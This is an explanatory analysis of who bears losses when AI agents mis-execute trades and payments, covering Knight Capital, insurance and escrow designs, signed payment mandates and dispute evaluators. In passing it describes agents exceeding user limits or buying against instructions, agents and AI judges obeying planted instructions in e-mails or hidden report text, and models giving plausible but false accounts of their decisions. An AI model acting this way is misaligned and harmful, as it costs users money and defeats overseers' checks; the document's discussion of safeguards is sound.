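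These rules are hard on someone whose agent has bought 900 unwanted shares, but there are good reasons for them. The seller got a fair price, did nothing wrong and may already have spent the $50,000, and the shares may have been resold. Nobody in the market can see what the user told the agent, and if claiming a mistake were enough to cancel a trade, people would do so mainly for trades that lost money. Reimbursement by the provider or an insurer avoids these problems because it compensates the user without taking anything from the seller.

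### Best execution and limits on orders

Brokers also have a duty of "best execution". FINRA requires them to use reasonable diligence to find the best market for a trade, so that the customer gets as favourable a price as conditions allow. If the broker pays $50.04 for 1,000 shares that were available elsewhere at $50, the customer may have a complaint worth $40. The duty does not cover the 900 unwanted shares, since a broker can get a good price for an order the customer never meant to place. European law similarly requires firms to seek the best result for the client, but they must follow any specific instruction they receive.

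A rule that works before the trade looks more promising. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule in 2010. It requires brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar trading system to reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) also requires controls that reject orders with an inappropriate price or size, "on an order-by-order basis or over a short period of time", and orders that look like duplicates.

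These controls would probably let the order for 1,000 shares through, because they mainly protect the market and the broker, and $50,000 is a small order in a widely traded company. FINRA's *Market Access Controls* also describes how a check that compares an order's price with the market price can miss a huge market order, which has no price limit to compare. FINRA recommends comparing the order's size with the average daily trading volume. That would catch an order large enough to move the price, but hardly any mistakes by ordinary savers.

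Limits that the user sets work better for small accounts. If the user puts $6,000 into the agent's account and doesn't allow borrowing, the broker will reject an order for $50,000. A limit on each trade is weaker, because an agent that can spend $500 at a time and trades once a minute could spend $195,000 in a normal trading day if the account held that much.

### Knight Capital

Repeated small orders can add up to a large loss. On 1 August 2012, the automated order system at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, received 212 small orders from retail customers. It was supposed to split each one into smaller orders, send them to the market and stop once it had bought or sold the right number of shares. Instead, it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes, involving over 397 million shares. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $2.2 million for each customer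 order.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the cause to a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed trades and never checked whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on only seven of eight servers. The new software reused a signal that had once switched Power Peg on, so the signal activated Power Peg on the eighth server, which began sending orders with no working count to stop it.

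The trades averaged about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of a single order would not have caught the problem. Comparing the orders leaving the system with those entering it would have caught it, but the SEC found that Knight had no such check. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unmatched trades accumulated, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. Its system had also sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened, but they weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them.

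The New York Stock Exchange identified irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to City AM's *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. One of them, Wizzard Software, had risen from $3.50 to $14.76. Even in those six stocks, the exchange cancelled only trades at least 30% away from the opening price, Daily Maverick reported. All other trades stood, including many at prices that Knight's orders had distorted. The SEC found that this distortion had given some other traders worse prices and others better ones.

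Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC called its first case under the market access rule. Knight also bore the much larger trading loss, because the unwanted shares had ended up in its own account. If a customer's agent had sent the same orders from the customer's account, they would have counted as the customer's trades and the customer would have owed the money. Knight would have had to pay only if the customer couldn't.

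### What brokers and regulators say about agents

Robinhood's terms leave customers with the risk of an agent's mistakes. Robinhood (2026) also said in its launch statement that it does not supervise, monitor or audit outside agents. Federal law voids any term that waives a broker's duties under the securities laws or FINRA's rules, so Robinhood can't disclaim best execution. But no rule clearly requires a broker to pay for a wrong order sent by a customer's own agent, so the disclaimer may well hold in that case, which is the most common one.

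Robinhood's position is weaker for the ready-made agents it launched in September, because it runs the software that turns a customer's words into an order. Roberts reports that Robinhood regards these agents' suggestions and actions as like the customer asking the internet or a friend. That comparison may be reasonable when an agent suggests a bad investment, but it is much less convincing when a customer asks for 100 shares and the agent buys 1,000. The customer wasn't asking for advice, so the case looks more like that of the broker who misheard the phone call.

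Customers can catch some mistakes by approving each trade, which is the default setting according to the comparison site Finder. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* warned employees testing the company's own agent before release that pausing it would not cancel orders already submitted. The customer terms may differ, but the warning matches how trading normally works.

FINRA warned in December 2025 that agents may act beyond the user's "actual or intended scope and authority" (FINRA). A year later it advised brokers to limit agents' access and keep them out of trading and payment systems, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). The advice appears to concern agents that brokers use in their own work, but it is hard to reconcile with brokers inviting millions of customers to let agents trade.

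The SEC has been quieter. In June 2026 Foster and Sherman (2026) and other Democrats in Congress asked it 13 questions about trading agents. These included whether a broker's duties, including supervision and best execution, change when a customer uses an outside agent, and whether the SEC had required safeguards such as limits on order size or a process for customer disputes. They asked for answers by 31 July. A blogger who looked for a public reply two weeks later found none (elmerdata.ai (2026), in *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*).

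### Little evidence on following orders

Public contests mostly rank trading agents by profit, so they don't supply the missing error rates. In Alpha Arena, a 2025 contest, AI models each traded cryptocurrency with $10,000 and competed for the highest return. Ranking by return can even place an agent higher for ignoring its instructions. In a rising market, an agent that buys 1,000 shares when told to buy 100 will make more money than one that buys 100.

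Ling and colleagues found that some models break an investment limit when pursuing a return target. This is the closest evidence, but it doesn't show how often an agent buys the wrong share or sends an order twice. A useful test would give agents many precise orders, some easy to confuse, and check the share, direction, size, price and time of every resulting trade.

Robinhood may already have the data. Its support team can compare a customer's instructions with what the agent did, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*. An insurer would learn more from a sample of those comparisons than from any contest.

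### Triggers a contract could state

A reimbursement contract needs triggers, the events that entitle the user to payment. All seven misexecutions in the table could be triggers, as long as the user's instruction settles the point in dispute. "Buy 100 shares of ROAR today for no more than $50" specifies the share, direction, size, price and time, so anyone with the instruction and the trade record can check whether the trade complied. FINRA makes a similar distinction for human brokers. If the customer has named the security and a definite amount, the broker may choose the time and price, normally only for that day. Wider discretion generally requires written authority.

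Some triggers need an extra definition. A duplicate is easy to identify only if each instruction has its own number, because a user may want to buy 100 shares twice. An order for $200 of shares needs a small tolerance for rounding and price changes. Robinhood's sample instruction to buy after a 2% fall does not specify whether the fall is measured from yesterday's close or today's high, or whether two falls in one day mean two purchases. The agent could restate the instruction in a standard form for the user to confirm before the first trade.

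If the agent misreads "100" as "1,000" and the user confirms the order without noticing, the insurer will argue that the user ordered 1,000. A contract that allows this argument is cheap to administer but gives no protection against one of the most likely mistakes. It would be fairer to judge the trade against the original instruction whenever the confirmed order plainly contradicts it, perhaps with the user bearing a fixed share of the loss for not checking.

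Most of these triggers don't work when the instructions are vague. In another of Robinhood's samples, the user asks an agent to build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain. If the shares fall by 30%, nobody can say what the instructed trade would have earned, because thousands of portfolios fit the description. The contract could still cover breaches of set limits, such as a maximum total investment, a ban on borrowing or a list of permitted assets. If the user sets a limit of $5,000, the agent invests $8,000 and the shares fall by 30%, the $900 lost on the extra $3,000 is a misexecution loss, and the user bears the other $1,500.

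Under the ARS, a claimant must specify a trigger and a sum, but Hua and colleagues leave the parties to decide how to calculate the loss. A contract covering trades should therefore specify the formula, when to value the shares and how to treat gains. Without those terms, the user with 900 extra shares could claim $2,700 at Tuesday's price or $9,000 at Friday's.

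## How can money be protected if the agent must hold it before the result is known?

Escrow protects a fee, but not money that an agent has to spend to do the job. In Hua and colleagues' currency exchange example, if the agent sent Andy's $10 to the wrong account, he would get back only his $2 fee.

Ordinary contracts often have the same weakness, because they tie compensation to the price of the service. Cheng Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms limit the companies' liability to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under such a limit, a firm that pays $500 a month could normally claim at most $6,000, even if an agent lost $100,000.

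Some currency swaps can avoid the problem. If both currencies exist as tokens on the same blockchain, a smart contract can swap them in a single step and cancel the trade if the user would receive less than an agreed amount. This doesn't work for paying an electricity bill from a bank account, or for an agent that trades over several hours. For such jobs, the agent receives the money under the ARS, but somebody else agrees beforehand to bear the loss.

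### The procedure for entrusted funds

The fee stays in escrow throughout, and a second procedure governs the $10. Two agents may be involved: the provider's agent, which makes the exchange, and an assistant that negotiates and signs for Andy. The settlement system is the software or company that holds and moves the money. Once both sides have signed the agreement, the job goes through these steps:

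| Step | Who acts | Andy's exchange | If they refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for cover | Provider | Asks for the release of $10 | Job goes no further |
| Decision | Underwriter | Approves, for a $0.20 premium and a $1 deposit | User may accept the risk, if the agreement allows it; otherwise the job ends |
| Premium | User in person | Pays $0.20 | User accepts the risk or the job ends |
| Deposit | Provider | Locks up $1 | User accepts the risk or cancels |
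| Approval | User, assistant or underwriter | Sign for the release | Money stays put |
| Release | Settlement system | Sends $10 to the agent | – |
| Execution evidence | Provider | Submits the bank's receipt | No evaluation |
| Evaluation | Evaluator | Records a pass or fail, and any covered failure | No settlement |
| Deposit settled | Settlement system | Returns the $1 or takes it | – |
| Claim | User | States the failure, the loss and the evidence | No payout |
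| Payout | Underwriter | Pays the loss, up to a limit | User has to enforce the agreement |

Only a human can pay the premium, so an assistant can't buy cover by itself. If the job ends before the release, the settlement system returns the deposit. The agreement determines whether the user also gets the premium back.

As with the fee, the procedure stalls if the provider goes silent, because a claim depends on an evaluation that starts only after the provider submits evidence. If a provider took the $10 and submitted nothing, its $1 would stay locked up, but Andy couldn't claim. Other designs set deadlines. Ethereum's *ERC-8183*, a standard for escrowed jobs, lets anyone trigger a refund after a job expires, though only of money still in escrow. In the design by Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, a provider loses the case if it doesn't hand over its records within three days of a claim. An ARS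 agreement should similarly treat missing evidence as a covered failure.

### Who has to sign

The first part of the release rule concerns signatures. Let A, U and H stand for valid signatures from the assistant, the underwriter and the human user. Then

ReleaseAuth = A and (U or H).

If Andy acts directly, there is no assistant and A counts as true, so one signature is enough. If an assistant acts for him, both the assistant and either Andy or the underwriter must sign.

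| Signatures | User acts directly | Assistant acts for the user |
|---|---|---|
| User only | Enough | Not enough |
| Underwriter only | Enough | Not enough |
| User and underwriter | Enough | Not enough |
| Assistant only | – | Not enough |
| Assistant and user | – | Enough |
| Assistant and underwriter | – | Enough |

If Andy's assistant crashes, he and the underwriter can't release the money without it. This is inconvenient, but the money is safe in the meantime.

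The second part of the rule concerns who bears the risk:

ReleaseReady = ReleaseAuth and (cover bound or risk accepted).

Cover becomes binding once the underwriter has approved the job and the user has paid the premium. A human accepts the risk by signing a statement that takes on all of it, which Hua and colleagues call an override. The settlement system must also check that the amount and destination match the agreement, so that nobody can obtain $100 under an agreement for $10.

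When there is cover, the assistant and the underwriter can release the $10 without asking Andy again. The underwriter has a reason to be careful because its own money is at stake, but it only needs to know whether the job is likely to lead to a claim. The ARS protects Andy much better from the provider's agent than from his own assistant. If he wanted Australian dollars but his assistant wrote "Canadian" in the agreement, a perfect exchange into Canadian dollars would pass the evaluation, and nobody would owe him anything. His best chance to catch the mistake would be when he signs for the premium, if the request shows him the terms.

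The signatures also have no effect on what happens after the release. As *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) points out, a correctly authorised payment can still go to the wrong recipient and may be impossible to recover.

### Who gains and who loses

The table shows how much each party gains or loses in Andy's example. It leaves out the provider's costs and assumes that the underwriter's limit is at least $10 and that a forfeited deposit helps to pay the claim.

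| Outcome | Andy | Provider | Underwriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange succeeds | −$2.20 | +$2.00 | +$0.20 |
| Agent loses $0.50 | −$0.20 | −$0.50 | +$0.20 |
| Agent loses all $10 | −$0.20 | −$1.00 | −$8.80 |
| Agent loses all $10, no cover | −$10.00 | $0 | $0 |

If the exchange succeeds, the bank's receipt shows that the right amount of Canadian dollars arrived on time, and the evaluator passes the job. The provider receives its $2 fee and gets its $1 deposit back. Andy has his Canadian dollars and has paid $2.20 for the service. This is a very high price for exchanging $10, but the figures are only meant to illustrate the procedure.

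Now suppose the agent sends the $10 to a stranger, who keeps it. The receipt shows the wrong account, so the evaluator marks the job as failed and records an unauthorised transfer. Andy gets his $2 fee back and claims $10. The provider's deposit covers $1 of the claim and the underwriter pays the other $9. Since the underwriter has already received $0.20, it loses $8.80, and Andy loses only the premium.

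If every failure loses the whole $10 and the chance of failure is p, the underwriter's average profit per job is $0.20 − $9p. It breaks even when p is about 2.2%, or one failure in 45 jobs. If one job in ten failed, the underwriter would lose an average of 70 cents per job.

The agreement needs to specify what happens to a forfeited deposit. Hua and colleagues explain that it offsets what the underwriter owes, but their payout formula is the smaller of the loss and the limit, with no deduction for the deposit. If the deposit went straight to Andy and the underwriter also paid the full claim, he would receive $11 for a $10 loss. If the limit were $6, it would be unclear whether he should get $6 or $7.

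### If the provider refuses the deposit

Suppose the underwriter approves the job, Andy pays the $0.20, and the provider then refuses to lock up $1. Under the step-by-step procedure, Andy must either cancel or accept the whole risk. But the definition of bound cover requires only the approval and the premium, so under it he would still be covered. Hua and colleagues treated such a job as uncovered when they simulated the ARS, with no premium and no reimbursement.

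If Andy goes ahead and the agent loses the $10, he can cite the definition and claim the money. The underwriter can reply that he signed a statement accepting the risk. The underwriter has the better argument, since it offered the $0.20 premium on condition that there was a deposit, and would lose $9.80 without one. But if it doesn't pay the claim, it shouldn't keep the premium either. The procedure for returning premiums covers only cancelled jobs, so Andy could lose $10.20, more than he would have lost if he had never asked for cover.

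The definition could also cause trouble in software. A program that followed the steps in order would still stop and wait for Andy's decision. A program that checked only the release rule would find that cover was bound, and could release the $10 with neither a deposit nor an override. A better definition would be:

cover bound = underwriter approved and premium paid and (no deposit required or deposit locked).

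Collecting the premium only after the provider has locked up the deposit would solve the refund problem too.

### An override that users click through

Some users have good reasons to accept the risk, such as knowing the provider well or having little money at stake. Hua and colleagues require a human to sign the override, so an assistant can't accept the risk for its user unless it has access to the user's signing key.

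The protection is weak if users sign without thinking. The ARS doesn't specify what users must see before signing, how long they have to decide, or how much money they can put at risk. A provider that didn't want to tie up money in deposits could refuse to make any and show the user a "Continue" button instead. It would earn its fee if the job went well and lose only that fee if it went badly. Users would then bear the losses from their agents' mistakes, much as they do under the American banks' new terms, except that they would accept the risk one job at a time.

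In the simulation, half of users go ahead without cover after a provider refuses the deposit. Providers agree to a negligible deposit 90% of the time, and this falls steadily to 10% for a deposit as large as the entrusted sum. If the deposit is a tenth of the sum, as in Andy's case, providers refuse 18% of the time and 9% of jobs go ahead uncovered. If the deposit equals the whole sum, 45% go ahead uncovered and 10% go ahead with cover. The simulated underwriter requires larger deposits for riskier jobs, so the riskiest jobs are the most likely to go ahead uncovered. Hua and colleagues chose these rates and did not observe them in real users. But if real users go ahead after a refusal nearly as often, requiring larger deposits could leave many of the people who most need cover without it.

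An agreement could make careless overrides less likely by banning them above a set amount, such as $500, or by cancelling the job unless the user acts. The override request could also include a plain warning about the possible loss: "If this exchange fails, you could lose $10,000 and nobody will repay you." The ARS already lets an agreement rule out an override after the underwriter rejects a job, but it always offers the user one after a provider refuses the deposit. It should let agreements rule out overrides in that case too.

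### Losses above the released sum

In Lichtenberg's $10,000 exchange in Fortune, the agent makes a leveraged bet. Suppose it uses the $10,000 to support a $500,000 position in a currency, and the currency then falls by 2.5%. The loss is $12,500, so the user loses the $10,000 and owes the broker another $2,500. If the underwriter's limit is $10,000, the user must pay the $2,500 themselves. This can't happen in the simulation, where the loss from an uncovered failure always equals the sum released.

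The user could buy a higher limit, but it would usually be cheaper to release the money into an account that can't borrow. The agent could then lose no more than $10,000.

Limiting the amount released also works only if the agent receives money rather than access to an account. Hua and colleagues intend the ARS to cover jobs in which the user gives the agent financial authority, which could include the password to an account holding far more than the agreed sum. An underwriter should therefore check what the agent can access before setting a limit.

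### An underwriter that cannot pay

Cover is worth little if the underwriter runs out of money. The ARS allows underwriters to keep money for claims in a separate vault but doesn't require them to. Without a vault, the underwriter pays claims from its general funds.

The simulation leaves out this risk, because it counts covered users as fully repaid no matter how much the underwriter has lost. In one run, the underwriter judged every job to be free of risk, so it charged no premium and ended with a balance of −67,483. Hua and colleagues found the largest reductions in users' losses, up to 91%, when the underwriter underestimated risk this badly, because cheap cover attracted many users. A real underwriter would have stopped paying claims long before its balance fell that low.

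*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a stricter rule. An agent's operator posts a bond, and the agent may start a new action only if the bond covers the maximum payout on that action and on everything still open. Under this rule, an ARS underwriter with $1,000 could cover 111 exchanges like Andy's at a time, since it owes at most $9 on each after the deposit. Without the rule, it might cover 500, of which about 11 would fail at the break-even failure rate and cost it $100. But if a faulty update made the agents fail on all 500, it would owe $4,500.

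Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated such bursts of failures with a bond ten times the maximum payout. The bond covered eight jobs failing together but not 16. Holding enough money for every job to fail would prevent shortfalls, but the underwriter would have to set aside $9 to earn $0.20 from each exchange.

Their design excludes irreversible transfers, because the harm can be neither undone nor reliably measured in advance, so it would not cover Andy's exchange if the transfer were irreversible. That seems too cautious for a $10 transfer, where the most Andy can lose is known. For losses it does cover, the design calls for repairing the damage first, for example by restoring a deleted database from a backup, and then paying for what couldn't be repaired. Trying to recover Andy's money first also makes sense whenever there is a chance of success. If the stranger returned $7, the underwriter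 and the provider would have to cover only $3 between them. The ARS has no such step, and it doesn't specify who keeps money that comes back after the underwriter has paid.

The scheme from Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues has no underwriter. The provider puts money into a reserve and promises, for instance, that its agent will never pay a merchant outside an approved list. A user who proves a violation receives a fixed sum from the reserve. All the provider's users share the reserve, and it pays claims in the order they are filed, so later claimants wait if it runs short. A dishonest provider could also open its own sessions, make its agent break the promise in them, and claim the whole reserve before real users do. Users can check the reserve before they start, but none of it is set aside for them. An ARS deposit is safer in this respect because the provider locks it up for one job.

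### Margin and performance bonds

Unlike an ARS deposit, the margin that traders post with a clearing house changes as prices move. A trader might post $1,000 to hold a futures contract, which is an agreement to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. If the contract loses $600 today, the trader normally has to pay in that amount by the next day. If the trader doesn't pay, the clearing house can close the position, usually before the losses exceed the margin. If the margin doesn't cover the losses, the clearing house can typically draw on some of its own capital and on a fund that all its member firms pay into.

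An ARS deposit stays the same while the agent works, and there is no shared fund to draw on if the underwriter fails. A daily check like the clearing house's could help with an agent that trades for a week, because the provider would have to add to the deposit or stop trading as losses grew. It wouldn't help with a transfer to the wrong account, which loses everything at once. Margin also protects the other side of the trade, so it doesn't compensate a customer whose own broker bought the wrong contract.

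A performance bond is closer to what Andy needs, since it protects the client from the firm doing the work. If a builder abandons work on a $200,000 house, the surety company may hire another builder or pay the client, up to the limit of the bond. The surety can then demand the money back from the original builder, who has usually signed a promise to repay it.

Unlike a surety, the underwriter in the ARS has no right to recover its payout from the provider responsible for the agent. After the agent loses Andy's $10, the provider pays $1 and the underwriter loses $8.80, after counting its $0.20 premium. If the underwriter could recover its payout, the provider would pay the full $10 and the underwriter would keep its premium. That would be fairer when the provider is a large company, and its promise to repay might make a deposit unnecessary. If the provider had no assets, the underwriter could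 recover almost nothing and would still need the deposit.

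## Who decides whether the agent failed, and on what evidence?

Before anyone can refund a fee, seize a deposit or pay a claim, someone must establish what happened. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. If the agent pays $1,150, the dispute is about what the user allowed. If the agent's provider and the ticket seller disagree over which seats the agent ordered, the dispute is about what the agent did. If the agent ordered seats near the stage but the seller sent tickets for another night, the dispute is about whether the result met the terms. A signed record is good evidence of what the user allowed and what the agent ordered, but not of what the seller delivered.

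### AP2's signed mandates

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open set of rules for recording a user's permission so that merchants and payment companies can check it. *Agents of Commerce* describes three kinds of mandate, or signed permission, in the first version. The newer version, described in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Either can be closed, approving one specific basket, or open, setting limits for a basket the agent has yet to find.

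When the user is present, a purchase goes through five steps:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a description of it, which commits the merchant to supplying those goods at that price.
2. The agent drafts two closed mandates and sends them to a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code instead of an AI model.
3. The user reads the details and signs both mandates, for example with a fingerprint. Each contains a hash of the merchant's description, so nobody can later attach it to a different basket.
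4. The company that holds the user's card details checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token.
5. The merchant checks the checkout mandate against the basket, and its payment processor checks that the payment is for that basket. Both send back signed receipts.

When a user wants concert tickets but won't be there when they go on sale, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks it should buy. The user then signs open mandates, which can limit the merchants, the items and their quantity, the amount, the card and the date. Once the tickets are on sale, the agent signs the closed mandates itself and presents them with the open ones. The seller checks the basket against the user's limits, and the payment companies check the price. A seller who is unsure what the user wants can require the user to come back and confirm.

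AP2 forbids the agent to present further open mandates until somebody has rejected the last ones, so that it can't buy the tickets twice. But the agent has to follow this rule itself, and if a faulty agent ignored it, the user would depend on the seller or a payment company to notice that the agent had already used the same permission to buy two tickets.

### Verifiable Intent's chain of credentials

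Mastercard released a similar specification, Verifiable Intent, in March 2026. It developed the specification with Google, and Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, presented it as a tamper-resistant record of what the user authorised. The version in Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft numbered 0.1, uses a chain of three signed credentials when the user is absent:

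| Who signs | What the credential contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Company that issued the card details | User's identity, last four digits of the card, key on the user's device | About a year |
| User's device | Limits on the purchase, agent's key | One to 30 days |
| Agent | Final basket for the merchant, final payment for the card network | About five minutes |

Each credential names the key that must sign the next one. A thief who copied the user's limits could not use them without the agent's key. If the user is present, the chain has only two credentials, because the user signs the final purchase and the agent merely passes it on.

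The credentials also allow selective disclosure, which means the agent reveals only the facts that each recipient needs. The signed part contains hashes of individual facts. The recipient hashes the facts it receives and compares the results with the signed hashes. The card network can therefore check that $900 is within the limit without learning which concert the user is going to.

This privacy makes disputes slightly harder to investigate, because the bank may have the payment record but not the basket. Matching codes let an investigator tell that the two records belong together, but someone still has to get the basket record from the merchant or the agent. AP2 splits its records in the same way. Its specification says that an automatic way to fetch the checkout mandate would be very useful, but leaves it for later.

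Google and Mastercard have contributed both designs to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in. Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, says AP2 defines the user's permission and Verifiable Intent proves it. In practice the two overlap a good deal, and either could change as FIDO turns them into standards.

### A broken limit and a misread request

Suppose the agent tries to pay $1,150 for the tickets. Under either system, a payment company should compare that with the signed limit of $1,000 and refuse. If it lets the payment through, the records contain both the user's limit and the agent's signature on the larger amount, so the evaluator only has to compare the two amounts to see that the company should have rejected the payment.

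Suppose the user asks for seats "close to the main stage", meaning the first few rows, and the agent pays $900 for two seats 60 metres away. The payment passes every check. AP2 has no built-in limit for "close to the main stage". Anyone can add a new kind of limit, but they must supply an algorithm for checking it. "Rows 1 to 10" would work, but "close" would not until somebody defined it. Verifiable Intent lets a user record a product's name, brand, colour and size, but only as information. If an agent bought the wrong size, the purchase would still go through, though the record would be useful evidence for a complaint.

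The agent could instead turn "close" into a list of acceptable ticket codes for blocks A to F, which the user then signs. If block F is 60 metres away, the user has still approved it on record. The agent that misread the request also drafted the document meant to prove what the user wanted, and a user who doesn't know the seating plan is unlikely to notice the mistake.

Wagman accepts that signed mandates are necessary but points out that a signature can't prove the agent interpreted the user's preferences correctly. Wagman wants mandates to include priorities, acceptable trade-offs, and when the agent should ask the user, such as before any nonrefundable booking. This would settle more cases, but writing down every preference in advance may take users longer than making the booking themselves.

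A clear instruction can also be missing from the record of the payment. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel imagines a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task.

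AP2 would probably stop this purchase if the retailer required a mandate, because the user never signed one. But if the agent has standing access to the user's shopping account, it can still order from a retailer that doesn't ask for a mandate. The AI AGENT Act, a Senate bill Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records. Luitel notes that the bill would not expressly require evidence that links the records of different companies.

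### Receipts and logs

The bank receipt in Andy's currency exchange can show that the $10 went to a stranger, but not why the agent chose that account. The provider's signature on the submission proves who sent the receipt, but the receipt could still be fake. An evaluator should therefore get a copy directly from the bank, especially when a fake receipt could let the provider keep a large deposit.

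The agent's logs can supply some of the missing evidence. They might show that the agent read an e-mail with planted instructions just before it changed the payee. But the provider usually keeps the logs and could edit or lose them. If the provider sent a hash of each entry to an outsider as the agent worked, others could check whether the entry had been changed later, though not whether it was true when written. The log of what the agent read and did is better evidence than the agent's own explanation, because a model can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its decision.

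### Choosing an evaluator

The main options for deciding whether the result met the terms are a program, an AI judge, a human arbitrator and the staff who handle card disputes. The costs and times in the table are rough estimates.

| Evaluator | Best suited to | Cost and speed | How a party could deceive it | How a party could bribe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | Amounts, accounts, deadlines | Almost free; seconds | Pass the test without doing the job properly | Pay whoever writes or runs the program |
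| AI judge | Reports, long logs, small disputes over wording | Cents to a few dollars; minutes | False evidence, hidden instructions to the judge | Pay whoever chooses the model and its instructions |
| Human arbitrator | Large or unusual disputes | Often hundreds of dollars or more; weeks or months | False evidence, more documents than anyone has time to read | Pay the arbitrator, or promise more work |
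| Card dispute staff | Complaints that fit a network's categories | Usually free for the cardholder; weeks or months | False complaints or false proof of delivery | Pay a member of staff, who may not control the final decision |

An automatic check can confirm that a market report contains sales figures for ten companies, but a provider could pass it by making up the figures. An AI judge might notice that they are implausible, but it might also obey hidden white text in the report instructing it to pass the job. Card dispute staff have long experience of false claims, but their work is slow. In April 2026 Visa announced six dispute tools, some of which use AI, to reduce the billions of dollars that it attributes to inefficient and outdated processes.

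The table omits accuracy because comparable error rates for the four are not available. Accuracy is hard to measure in real disputes because the parties seldom agree on the right answer, even afterwards. A better test would use staged jobs, where researchers know whether the agent failed and plant false receipts in some cases. It should also swap the order in which the judge reads the two sides' cases, because agents in Magentic Marketplace strongly favoured the first offer they received. The test should include judges built on the same model as the agent, since they may share its blind spots. Even two different models shared blind spots in Bank-World.

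Even a fairly accurate evaluator can make most of its refunds by mistake. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 jobs fail, and the evaluator misjudges 5% of successful jobs and 5% of failed ones. It catches 19 of the 20 failures, but it also wrongly marks 49 of the 980 successful jobs as failed. Of the 68 refunds, 49 go to users who received what they ordered.

Reviewing the 68 failed jobs again would correct most of these errors. But if each job is a $50 report and a human arbitrator charges $200, reviewing them all would cost $13,600 to settle disputes over $3,400. A second AI judge, built on a different model, makes more sense for such small sums, while a human arbitrator is worth the fee for a $10,000 currency exchange.

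### Who gains from a false ruling

Suppose an agent loses all $10,000 in a covered exchange, the fee is $2 and the provider has put down a $1,000 deposit. If the evaluator wrongly passes the job, the provider gains $1,002 compared with an honest ruling, the underwriter avoids paying $9,000 and the user loses $10,002. An evaluator who earns $5 per case would need strong principles, or at least a fear of getting caught, to refuse a bribe from the provider or the underwriter.

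Evaluators' desire for repeat business may be a bigger problem than bribery. A provider that needs 10,000 evaluations a month can move to a more lenient evaluator, while a user with one complaint has no similar leverage. The ARS leaves the evaluation procedure to the agreement, and Hua and colleagues describe an "evaluator/arbiter" that both checks deliveries and decides disputes. An agreement should name a person or program other than the original evaluator to hear appeals. Choosing evaluators at random from a list both sides accept would also help.

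The draft dispute standard *ADRP* uses a list of vetted human or AI arbitrators, published by SwarmSync, the company behind the draft. The user accepts the list and the fee schedule when setting up the agent. This avoids a later argument about who should decide, but few users will investigate arbitrators they may never need.

### Card-network rules written for agents

Card networks traditionally distinguish payments that a cardholder makes in person or online from payments that a merchant starts later, with permission the cardholder has already given. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the American law firm FBT Gibbons, argues that agents' payments fit neither category. If an agent waits three weeks for a price to fall and then picks a shop, the cardholder isn't there to confirm the payment and may never have dealt with that shop.

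*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's new framework for AI agents' payments to 18 April 2026. According to FBT Gibbons, Visa's rulebook now requires identity verification and a special payment token for agents' purchases, while Mastercard's public processing rules did not mention agents at that time. Visa's separate Trusted Agent Protocol can reject a purchase outside the user's limits before the payment goes through.

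These provisions mostly concern who may pay and how to prove it. *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, a newsletter from the software company TinyFish, says that Visa's rules also require "cardholder-defined payment instructions" and that order confirmations be kept for 120 days. If those 120 days start when the order is placed, a seller could delete the confirmation for a ticket bought months ahead while the user could still dispute non-delivery.

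A user whose agent buys the wrong seats still has to file the complaint under a category written for human shoppers. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports that Chargebacks911 says the handling of contested agent payments remains largely unaddressed. The company helps merchants with disputes, so it would profit from their worries about this, but Visa's new provisions, as FBT Gibbons describes them, don't contradict its claim.

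American Express came closest to offering a remedy in April 2026, when it promised to protect eligible customers "in the future" from charges caused by an AI agent's error. The agent must be registered and must send American Express the customer's authenticated purchase intent. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* described the specification for registering agents as still under development. The protection would go well beyond ordinary dispute rights if the company counts a bad reading of "close to the main stage" as an error, but if it counts only breaches of a recorded limit, the protection would mostly cover payments that somebody should have blocked anyway.

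### Evidence without a remedy

Critics complain that AP2 can document a bad purchase in detail and still leave the user to pay for it. The specifications support this complaint, since both AP2 and Verifiable Intent put dispute resolution outside their scope. If an agent buys seats behind a pillar, the user could have every signed mandate and receipt and still not be owed any money.

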